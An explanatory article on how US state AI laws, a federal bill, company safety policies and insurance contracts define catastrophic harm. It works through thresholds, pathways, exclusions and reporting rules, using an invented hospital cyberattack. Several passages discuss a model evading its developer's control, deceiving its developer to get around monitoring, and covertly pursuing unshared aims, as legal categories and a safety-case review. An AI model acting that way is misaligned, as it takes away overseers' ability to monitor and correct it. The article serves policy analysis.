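# How AI laws, insurance contracts and company policies define catastrophic harm

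## What must a definition of catastrophic harm specify?

Laws on advanced AI, the safety policies of AI companies and insurance contracts all single out very large harms for special treatment, but under different names. Laws that California and New York enacted in 2025 require AI developers to plan for "catastrophic risk". The European Union regulates "systemic risk", OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT) has a policy on "severe harm", and insurers write their own definitions of a catastrophe into contracts. The thresholds for these harms also differ widely. Even AI developers have no standard figure, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

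Most of the AI rules concern frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models at a given time. The US laws identify them by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Insurers consider catastrophic harm in terms of money. An insurer collects premiums from many customers and promises to pay for certain losses. Reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy to cover their own largest losses.

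In an invented case, a criminal group uses an AI model to help write malicious software, then releases it. Over four days the software shuts down computers at 30 hospitals in three countries. Delayed treatment kills 40 patients and seriously injures another 25. Replacing equipment and restoring data costs $300 million, and the hospitals lose $900 million in income while they are closed.

Even with all the facts known, whether this event counts as a catastrophe depends on the definition. If the threshold is "more than 50 people", the event qualifies only if serious injuries count alongside deaths, which raises the total from 40 to 65. If it is "more than $1 billion", the event qualifies only if lost income counts, which raises the total from $300 million to $1.2 billion. Someone also has to decide whether the 30 closures make one incident, whether the model's help mattered, and whether the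 definition covers an attack that people directed.

### The parts of a definition

A definition must first specify what counts as harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD (a group of mostly rich democracies), lists harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. US state bills cover far fewer kinds of harm. They define it by casualties and dollar losses, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of AI rules by the think tank CSIS.

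A definition with a dollar threshold must specify which losses count toward it. Damage to property is narrower than economic loss, and the hospitals' lost income might count only as economic loss. Under California's law, SB 53, a fall in the value of equity does not count as loss of property (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026). If a listed company owned the hospitals and its shares lost $2 billion, that sum would add nothing to the total.

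A definition must also specify how much harm counts as catastrophic. The Frontier Model Forum gives two official examples. The UK's National Risk Register classifies an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of economic damage. The US emergency agency FEMA sets the level in words instead, including "extraordinary levels of mass casualties, damage, or disruption". Perset and Aranda also use words, defining an AI disaster as a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. The threshold set by such wording varies with the size of the place, since forty deaths might overwhelm a small island but barely strain a large city.

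Evaluators can disagree about whether a vaguely defined threshold has been crossed. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sensibly proposes that a threshold be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict. Some published thresholds fail this test. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes the death or grave injury of "thousands of people", and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the company only partial credit, in part because it does not state how many thousands.

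Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It claimed that the model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers do not share, but it did not define severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), an outside review, had to supply a definition: a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. DeepMind had written elsewhere that society, not the company, should decide which harms are severe. That is a reasonable view of who should decide, but a reviewer still needs to know which harms the claim covers.

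A definition like that one, which requires a "single incident", can exclude harms that are large only in total. Suppose a model helps 1,000 unconnected fraudsters steal $2 million each. The total is $2 billion, but a single-incident rule excludes all the thefts because each is far below $1 billion. Perset and Aranda put the phrase "series of events" into their definitions so that small incidents could add up to a serious one. The hospital attack is harder to classify because it involves one program and one criminal group but 30 sites in three countries. Reinsurance contracts deal with such cases through aggregation wording, which determines which losses count together as one event.

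Some definitions also have a pathway condition, which requires the harm to come about in a listed way. SB 53, archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has a short list that includes a model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and a model carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight. The hospital attack would probably not qualify, whatever its death toll, because criminals directed it. Other definitions start from the damage, including the one that *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) adopts and calls "effects-based".

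A definition must also specify how the model has to be linked to the harm. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) designed a form on which the person reporting an incident states how the AI system was involved, with options including direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act and human error. Definitions differ in which kinds of involvement they accept. The OECD's covers harm to which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads", while SB 53 requires that the model "materially contribute" to the harm.

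The hospital attackers might have written their software without any AI, only more slowly, so whether the model contributed depends on what it is compared with. A company can compare its model with the tools of a fixed past year or with everything else available now, including rival models. The second comparison measures marginal risk, the extra danger that one more model adds. It can lead to what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep", in which many models each add too little risk to exceed a threshold alone, but the total becomes large. Using a fixed year avoids this problem but holds a company to a standard that its competitors may ignore.

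Finally, a definition can include exclusions. SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the federal government and the risk from information that is already public in substantially similar form. If the model told the attackers only what they could have found on ordinary websites, the second exclusion could apply even if the attack met every other part of the definition. Insurance policies have exclusions too, and one for cyberattacks could leave the hospitals to bear the whole loss.

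### Harm, capability and risk thresholds

Damage is only one of the things a line can measure. A harm threshold depends on the size of the damage: more than 1,000 deaths, for example. A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, whether or not anyone has come to harm. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety policy sets one at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.)

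A risk threshold combines the probability of harm with its size. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives this example and suggests a possible AI version, in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points.

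Suppose one AI model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing 10,000 deaths in a year, and another is certain to cause 10. Expected deaths (the probability multiplied by the number of deaths) are 10 for both. A harm threshold of 50 deaths covers only the first model, while a risk limit based on expected deaths treats both the same. Regulators who think one disaster is worse than scattered accidents with the same expected toll can set several limits, with a lower permitted frequency for events that kill more people. Koessler and colleagues find that regulators use such sets of limits much more often than a single figure, at least for deaths.

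Ideally, a decision-maker would know the risk, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for AI. Aviation regulators have a long record of flights and a good understanding of how aircraft fail, and nothing comparable exists for a new model. Capabilities are easier to establish, because testers can check before release whether a model helps a novice with a dangerous task. But testers can't learn from this, for example, how many people want to attack hospitals or how well the hospitals can defend themselves. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when they make decisions. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the 12 company policies it examined in December 2025.

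Training compute is an even less direct measure of harm. Developers can count the operations, and even forecast them before training begins, so compute works as a crude first filter. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) acknowledges that a compute threshold may miss small models with harmful capabilities and catch large ones with only benign capabilities. For example, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek fell below California's threshold, although US government testing indicated that they were far more vulnerable to hijacking than similar American models.

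### Before the event and after it

Safety engineers distinguish potential sources of harm from harm itself. They call a potential source of harm a hazard, and define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies these terms to AI. Perset and Aranda similarly distinguish an AI incident, which has led to harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to harm. Under their definitions, a near miss is a hazard.

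Legal definitions also differ in whether they define a risk or an event. To apply a definition of a risk, someone has to imagine a chain of events and judge whether it is likely enough to take seriously. A model can pose such a risk even if it never hurts anyone. Someone applying a definition of an event examines deaths, losses and causes after the harm has occurred, and so doesn't need to estimate its probability.

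California's law defines both a risk and an event. A "catastrophic risk" is a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm above a high threshold, but the law does not specify a percentage for how likely that harm must be. A "critical safety incident" is an event that a developer must report, and its harm can be far below that threshold. For example, an incident qualifies if a developer loses control of a frontier model and one person is injured as a result.

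However, the line between potential and actual harm is not entirely clear. Under the same law, a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can be a reportable incident even if no one is hurt, provided that the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Legislators amended the bill to limit some other categories of incident to those that actually result in harm, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly.

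### What crossing a line can trigger

The consequences fall on different people at different times, and the person applying the line has different information each time.

| Consequence | Who applies the line | What they have to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a plan | The developer, before release | Imagined scenarios |
| Reporting to an authority | The developer, within hours or days | Early and incomplete facts |
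| Halting deployment | The developer, before or after release | Tests of the model and its safeguards |
| Immunity from suit | A court, perhaps years later | Evidence of the harm and of the developer's conduct |
| Payment of a claim | An insurer or reinsurer, after the loss | Bills, valuations and contract wording |
| Refusal of a claim | An insurer or reinsurer, after the loss | The cause of the loss and the exclusions |

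The most common legal duty is to publish a plan, which CSIS found in all nine sets of rules it compared. Provisions for halting appear mainly in company policies. Of the 12 policies METR reviewed, nine set conditions for stopping a planned deployment and eight for stopping development.

Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues (2025) argued in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor commissioned, that thresholds are imperfect but necessary, and that they should fit the goal of the policy. A threshold of 1,000 deaths may be about right for planning, since a company cannot write a detailed plan for every possible harm and might as well begin with the worst. The same threshold would be close to useless for reporting. Authorities want reports so that they can prevent the next attack, and the hospital attack, with 40 deaths at 30 hospitals, would warrant a report but fall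 below the threshold. For halting deployment, any count of actual deaths comes too late, so a company needs a threshold that it can check by testing the model.

Deciding when an insurer must pay requires yet another kind of threshold. A hospital with $10 million in repair bills wants to be paid whether or not anyone died elsewhere. Its insurer wants a threshold it can check against invoices, and has little use for one based on how capable the AI model was.

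Reusing a definition can also cause problems for lawmakers. The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident for AI systems, meaning finished products, but the reporting duty also covers the general-purpose models inside them. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that relying only on that definition for models would risk defeating the duty's purpose.

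When crossing a threshold brings duties, a developer gains from a high threshold, because fewer models and events reach it. If a law instead protected developers from lawsuits over harm above the threshold, they would gain from a low one. Suppose such a law set the threshold at more than 50 people and the hospital attack met its other conditions. The families of the 40 people killed could sue the developer if the law counted only deaths, but not if it also counted serious injuries, which would bring the total to 65.

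## What counts as catastrophic risk under US state law?

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a safety law for frontier models, and the three laws define catastrophic risk in almost the same words. The wording comes from California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, and which took effect on January 1, 2026. The definition mainly affects what developers must do before any harm occurs. A large developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarize its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, but they also must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

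Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a risk is catastrophic only if it meets every one of these conditions:

- The risk is "foreseeable and material".
- A developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model would "materially contribute" to the harm.
- The harm is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.
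- The harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model does at least one of three things: it gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, commits a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.
- None of three exclusions applies.

A model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer, including any later fine-tuning, can't pose a catastrophic risk in this sense, however capable it is. The Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future, and that the state might then need another law.

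### The risk and the developer's contribution to it

SB 53 does not define "foreseeable" or "material", and it sets no minimum probability for either. In ordinary legal usage, a foreseeable risk is one that a reasonable person could anticipate, and a material risk is significant enough to affect decisions. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that its model will help someone kill 100,000 people within a year. Most people would want the developer to plan for such an attack, but without a threshold in the law, the developer could argue that the probability is too small to be material.

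The developer's activities include storing and using a model as well as releasing it to the public. "Storage" covers the risk that thieves will copy the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine its output. "Use" covers models that the developer runs only inside the company. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

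"Materially contributing" to harm requires less than causing it. If a trained chemist makes a nerve agent with purchased equipment and asks a model for help with one difficult step, the model's help could be a material contribution even though the chemist did most of the work. The laws don't specify how large a contribution must be. Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that New York's legislators rejected a stricter test. An earlier version of their law would have required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and the developer's actions to be a "substantial factor" in it.

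### Casualties and property

Deaths and serious injuries count together, so the hospital attack, with 65 in total, exceeds the casualty threshold. Exactly 50 casualties or exactly $1 billion in damage would not be enough. Casualties and damage can't be combined, so an incident with 45 deaths and $900 million in damage meets neither threshold. The California Legislature did not define "serious injury", so a developer planning for a gas leak has to decide for itself whether a night in hospital qualifies.

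The law covers both damage to and loss of property, which can be "tangible or intangible". Intangible property includes patents and trade secrets, so the theft of trade secrets worth $1.2 billion would exceed the threshold. The law excludes lost equity value, so a fall in the victim's share price would not count towards the threshold.

Lost income, which made up most of the cost of the hospital attack, is harder to classify. The law does not mention income, and it refers to property rather than economic loss in general, so the more natural reading excludes income the hospitals had not yet earned. On that reading, only the $300 million for equipment and data counts, and the attack falls $700 million short of the property threshold.

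### The three pathways

The weapons pathway covers expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, but not help with an ordinary bomb. It can apply even if people direct the whole plot and the model only assists them. "Expert-level" is another undefined term. If a model supplied only undergraduate chemistry, its help might not count, even if that was all the attackers lacked.

For cyberattacks and crimes, the model must act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The crimes covered are conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft, including theft by deception, if a human had done it. This test is hard to apply because murder and theft depend on a person's state of mind, and the law doesn't say how to decide what a model intended. It's also unclear how much human involvement counts as meaningful. For example, a criminal might tell an AI agent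 to attack hospitals and then leave it to carry out the attack unsupervised.

These two pathways treat human misuse differently. A case can qualify if terrorists use a model to make a pathogen, but not if criminals use the same model to run a cyberattack that they direct themselves, even if the cyberattack kills more people.

The remaining pathway is for a model that evades the control of its developer or user. The model does not have to commit a crime, but evasion alone is not enough. As with the other pathways, there must also be a risk of harm above one of the two thresholds. Some invented events show how the conditions combine:

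| Event | Enough harm? | Listed pathway? | Is a foreseeable and material risk of this event catastrophic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert-level help with a nerve agent, which kills 60 people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same nerve agent kills 50 people and injures nobody | No | Yes | No |
| Criminals direct a cyberattack with software that a model helped write, killing or seriously injuring 65 people | Yes | No | No |
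| A model evades its developer's control and injures one person | No | Yes | No |

This reading is open to a grammatical objection. The words "arising from a single incident", which introduce the pathways, come directly after the words about property, so a reader could apply them to property damage alone. Any 51 deaths would then qualify, whatever the model had done. The Legislature's findings fit the stricter reading better, because they describe catastrophic risks in terms of hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, which correspond closely to the three pathways.

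Some published summaries get these conditions wrong. Gluck gives the casualty threshold as "50+" and the property threshold as "at least $1 billion", although the law requires more than 50 people or more than $1 billion. A difference of one casualty will rarely matter to a developer planning ahead, since nobody can forecast a death toll that exactly, but it could matter a great deal after an attack. Gluck's commentary also says the definition includes "additional model behaviors, such as evading developer control", which makes evasion sound like an alternative to mass casualties. The synopsis in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) refers to "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage", omitting serious injuries and all three pathways. Both documents describe the pathways correctly elsewhere.

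### The three exclusions

The exclusion for public information applies when a model's output is already available in "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data). A developer therefore can't use the exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer, which partly avoids the problem of risk creep. A developer can still point to textbooks and websites, but this might be difficult if its model combined scattered facts into working instructions. The exclusion also covers only information, so it doesn't apply when a model carries out a cyberattack by itself, even if the technique is well known.

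The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. This exclusion does not cover unlawful federal activity or any activity by state or foreign governments.

The law also excludes harm caused by a frontier model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. For example, the exclusion would apply if a faulty control program caused an explosion at a chemical plant that had used a frontier model only to write the program's user manual. The exclusion adds little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution, but it makes clear that harm does not count just because a model was part of the system.

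### Critical safety incidents

The duty to report an event depends on a separate list of critical safety incidents, and several of them involve far less harm. An event is on the list if:

- someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results;
- harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury; or
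- outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

If someone steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model, one injury is enough, even a minor one. No injury is required in cases of deception.

Property damage matters much less in this list. If a runaway model destroyed $900 million of equipment but hurt nobody and deceived nobody, its developer would not have to report it. The law does not contain the words "loss of property", which Gluck adds to the item on loss of control. Damage above $1 billion could still qualify as a materialized catastrophic risk.

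It's not obvious when a catastrophic risk has materialized. Suppose a model gives expert-level help with a nerve agent that could have killed 1,000 people, but the attack kills only 12. On a narrow reading, the risk was of more than 50 casualties, so it never materialized. On a broader reading, the danger the developer was supposed to manage did occur, and the 12 deaths are harm resulting from it. The text permits both readings. A cautious developer would report the attack, and the purpose of incident reporting favors doing so.

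California uses a second, wider pair of definitions for whistleblower protections. They cover all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and they count the theft of model weights as an incident even if it only damages property. An employee who works on these risks can therefore be legally protected for disclosing a danger from a smaller model, even though the company has no duty to report incidents involving that model.

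### The New York and Illinois versions

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the original provisions with ones that copy California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, including the pathways, exclusions and treatment of equity.

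The New York law differs more in scope. It applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. It also preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible for a harm. A developer could use this provision to dispute whether its model materially contributed to the harm, although the definition itself is unchanged. New York has no counterpart to California's whistleblower definitions.

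Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 into law as the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) dates the signing to July 7, but the local news outlet WGLT reported it on July 6 in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

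Pritzker signed the Senate's version of the bill, including its definitions. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the Senate adopted four amendments and passed the bill 52–5 on May 21, and the House passed it 110–0 six days later without further changes.

The definitions of catastrophic risk and critical incident in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* match California's on every point that determines what qualifies. Illinois uses the same definitions for whistleblowers, so it protects disclosures of catastrophic risk only when they concern frontier models.

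The main difference from the California and New York laws is a yearly audit. From January 1, 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party to check their compliance. The auditor will have a legal right to see the unredacted framework, including the capability thresholds the developer uses to identify catastrophic risk, and so can examine how the developer applies the definition. The duty to publish a framework also begins in 2028, a year after the act takes effect.

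### Reporting deadlines

All frontier developers have to report critical safety incidents, whatever their revenue. The normal deadline is much longer in California than in the other two states.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty begins | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
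| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or a reasonable belief | 72 hours after a reasonable belief |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |

A report's due date can depend as much on which event triggers the deadline as on the number of hours allowed. Suppose that on March 1, 2027, engineers find strong evidence that a model escaped their control and injured a worker. The danger has passed, and an investigation confirms the cause on March 8. Illinois would require a report by March 4, because the evidence on March 1 was enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred.

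New York's law allows 72 hours from a determination "or" from learning facts that support a reasonable belief. The safer deadline is March 4, three days after the company found the evidence. A developer might argue that it can wait until March 11, three days after the investigation ended, but that reading would make the belief clause almost redundant, because a reasonable belief nearly always comes before a final determination. In California, the report would be due on March 16 if the company "discovered" the incident when it found the evidence, or on March 23 if discovery required confirmation.

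Developers can amend a report when they learn more, which makes the shorter deadlines easier to meet than they look. In all three states, developers have to report only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also submit reports in California, through an online portal that the state's Office of Emergency Services runs and describes in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

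The reports are exempt from public-records requests in all three states. State agencies will instead produce anonymized yearly summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

### Who can change the definitions

California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year. These definitions determine which models and companies the law covers. The department can recommend changes, such as a different compute threshold, but only the Legislature can adopt them. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power.

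The California Department of Technology's first report is due by January 1, 2027. According to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, it will consider only public comments received before June 1, 2026. Its review must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The review does not cover the terms "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident". The Legislature can change the figures of 50 people and $1 billion at any time, but no agency is required to check whether they still make sense.

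New York gives its regulator more power. The new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the law and can consider additional reporting requirements. It could probably issue a rule explaining what "serious injury" means. It probably could not raise the threshold from 50 people to 100, because the legislature wrote that number into the law and did not expressly authorize the office to change it. The office can recommend such a change in its yearly reports, which begin in 2028. In Illinois, the emergency management agency can recommend updates to any part of the act in yearly reports starting in 2029.

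All three states let a developer follow a designated federal standard for incident reporting instead of the state's own if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. Illinois extends this to the rest of its act, but only if the federal standard also requires comparable independent audits. Congress has not yet passed a frontier AI law that would serve as such a standard. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals as of December 4, none of which would override stronger state laws.

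## How did 50 people and $1 billion become the usual figures?

The figures come from California's SB 53, and later lawmakers mostly copied them. New York and Illinois put them in their own laws, and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, repeats them. Anthropic also used SB 53's definition in its Advanced AI Framework, a policy proposal published in June 2026. Earlier bills used different figures and differed on whether a model's help with a cyberattack could count if people directed the attack.

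| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | Does help with a human-directed cyberattack count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | Yes, if the model gives precise instructions and the target is critical infrastructure |
| First RAISE text (June 2025) | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | No |
| SB 53 (July 2025 draft) | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Yes |
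| SB 53 (enacted September 2025) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | No |
| RAISE Act (amended March 2026) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | No |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 bill) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes, if it is help with a "cyber weapon" that is not publicly available |

### SB 1047

In 2024, California State Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, introduced SB 1047, a bill about "critical harm". The term included mass casualties from a CBRN weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight. Other grave harms of "comparable severity" counted too.

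SB 1047 did not define "mass casualties", so a court would have had to decide whether 40 deaths at 30 hospitals were enough. The final category made the definition of critical harm even less certain. Developers would have needed to know what the definition covered, because the bill would have prohibited them from releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he agreed that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not object to the $500 million figure, so the veto does not explain why later bills doubled it, and neither does the committee's synopsis of SB 53.

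### New York's first text

New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025. The bill kept the term "critical harm" but replaced "mass casualties" with a number. As Gluck explains, the bill defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". A large developer's model had to cause or "materially enable" the harm. Illinois SB 3444, a bill on developers' liability, also uses the term "critical harm".

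The stricter causation test applied only when another person inflicted the harm. It included the "substantial factor" and "probable consequence" requirements, and that person's conduct also had to be reasonably preventable.

This test could have excluded many cases of misuse. If 100 million people use a model and one of them makes a nerve agent with its help, the developer could argue that this was possible but never probable. New York's legislators had some reason to be strict. Their first text, like SB 1047, banned deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a loose test of causation would have made that ban very broad.

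SB 53's casualty threshold of 50 people is lower than New York's threshold of 100, although Gluck describes it as "higher". An attack that killed 70 people would exceed only SB 53's threshold.

### SB 53 from July to September 2025

In July 2025 SB 53 also had a threshold of 100 people, but its definition was otherwise mostly broader than the final law's. It counted damage to "rights in money or property" and covered all of a large developer's foundation models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The harm could arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", so a fraud ring that stole $1.2 billion from thousands of victims might have exceeded the $1 billion threshold. The final law requires a single incident, which makes that much harder to argue. The July list of dangerous capabilities also included assisting in a cyberattack.

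Legislators had removed all of these features by September. They narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

However, the threshold for people fell from 100 to 50, which made the definition broader. The committee's list of changes omits this one, and the concerns of the bill's opponents would hardly explain it. Legislators may have offered the lower number to the bill's supporters in return for the narrower pathways, but this is a guess. The property threshold stayed at $1 billion, so the ratio between the two doubled from $10 million per person to $20 million.

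The July draft covered assistance with cyberattacks, but the hospital attack's 65 casualties were below its threshold, so the attack could have qualified only if the hospitals' lost income counted as damage to rights in money. The amendments lowered the threshold enough to include 65 casualties, but the final law does not cover an attack that criminals direct.

### New York adopts California's text

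The March 2026 amendments to the RAISE Act replaced its definition with California's, which lowered New York's threshold from 100 people to more than 50. They also removed the "substantial factor" and "probable consequence" tests and the ban on deployment.

Governor Hochul said that the law built on California's framework and created a unified benchmark for the two states. Consistency is a good reason to match California, because a developer can assess its models once and use the results in both states, but it would have been an equally good reason to copy a threshold of 20 people or 500. Illinois used the same figures a few months later. By then, any state that chose another number would have had to justify the extra work for developers.

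### The federal bills of 2026

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have written existing federal AI programs into law and blocked state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The 269-page draft also required audits of the leading AI companies twice a year (Tech Times, 2026, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*). House Democrats rejected it within hours.

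Obernolte then turned part of the draft into a separate bill on frontier models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). He introduced it as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors.

Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will expire, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

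### How the FRONTIER Act differs from SB 53

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk in mostly the same words as California does. It has the same figures, single-incident rule, treatment of equity and three exclusions. The two differ in their pathways and in what developers must report.

| Provision | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | "Expert-level assistance" | "Assistance that is not publicly available" |
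| Weapons covered | CBRN | CBRN and cyber |
| Cyberattacks and crimes by a model | No meaningful human "oversight, intervention, or supervision" | No meaningful human "oversight or intervention" |
| Evading control | Covered | Covered |
| Unauthorized access to model weights | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury | Reportable without injury |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury | Reportable without injury |
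| Deceiving the developer | Reportable if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same |
| Normal reporting deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a reasonable belief |

For the weapons pathway, the FRONTIER Act replaces California's test of whether a model's help is expert-level with a test of whether that help is available elsewhere. Suppose a novice shows a model some laboratory notes, and the model points out an elementary mistake. This might not count in California because the help isn't expert-level, but it could count under the FRONTIER Act because no website could have given that answer about those particular notes.

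The phrase "not publicly available" is also open to dispute. A developer could argue that help was publicly available if a rival company's chatbot would have given the same help to anyone who asked. The exclusion for public information, copied from California, rules out this argument because it doesn't count foundation models as sources. The weapons pathway has no such limit. A court could read the limit into the pathway for consistency, or conclude that Congress left it out on purpose. The second reading would bring back risk creep.

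A developer could argue that its own model made the help publicly available. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes the test as assistance "not otherwise publicly available", which suggests that the sponsors meant to compare the model with other sources. Adding "otherwise" to the bill would make that clear.

Adding cyber weapons matters more for the hospital attack. The bill does not define a cyber weapon, but software that shuts down hospital computers would be a natural example. The attack has 65 casualties, and the cyber weapons provision does not require the model to act alone. A foreseeable and material risk of the attack would therefore count as catastrophic, unlike in California, provided that the model's help was not publicly available.

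Dropping the word "supervision" probably changes little, because it is hard to think of supervision that involves neither oversight nor intervention.

### Reports without injuries

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights even if nobody was hurt. SB 53 had the same rule in July 2025, before legislators narrowed it. The broader rule seems better suited to preventing harm. Thieves might keep the weights for months before using them to attack, and a report filed after the first injury would come too late to stop the attack.

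The disadvantage is that the rule also covers trivial events. An engineer who opens a file of model weights without permission has gained "unauthorized access", and the bill has no exception for minor cases.

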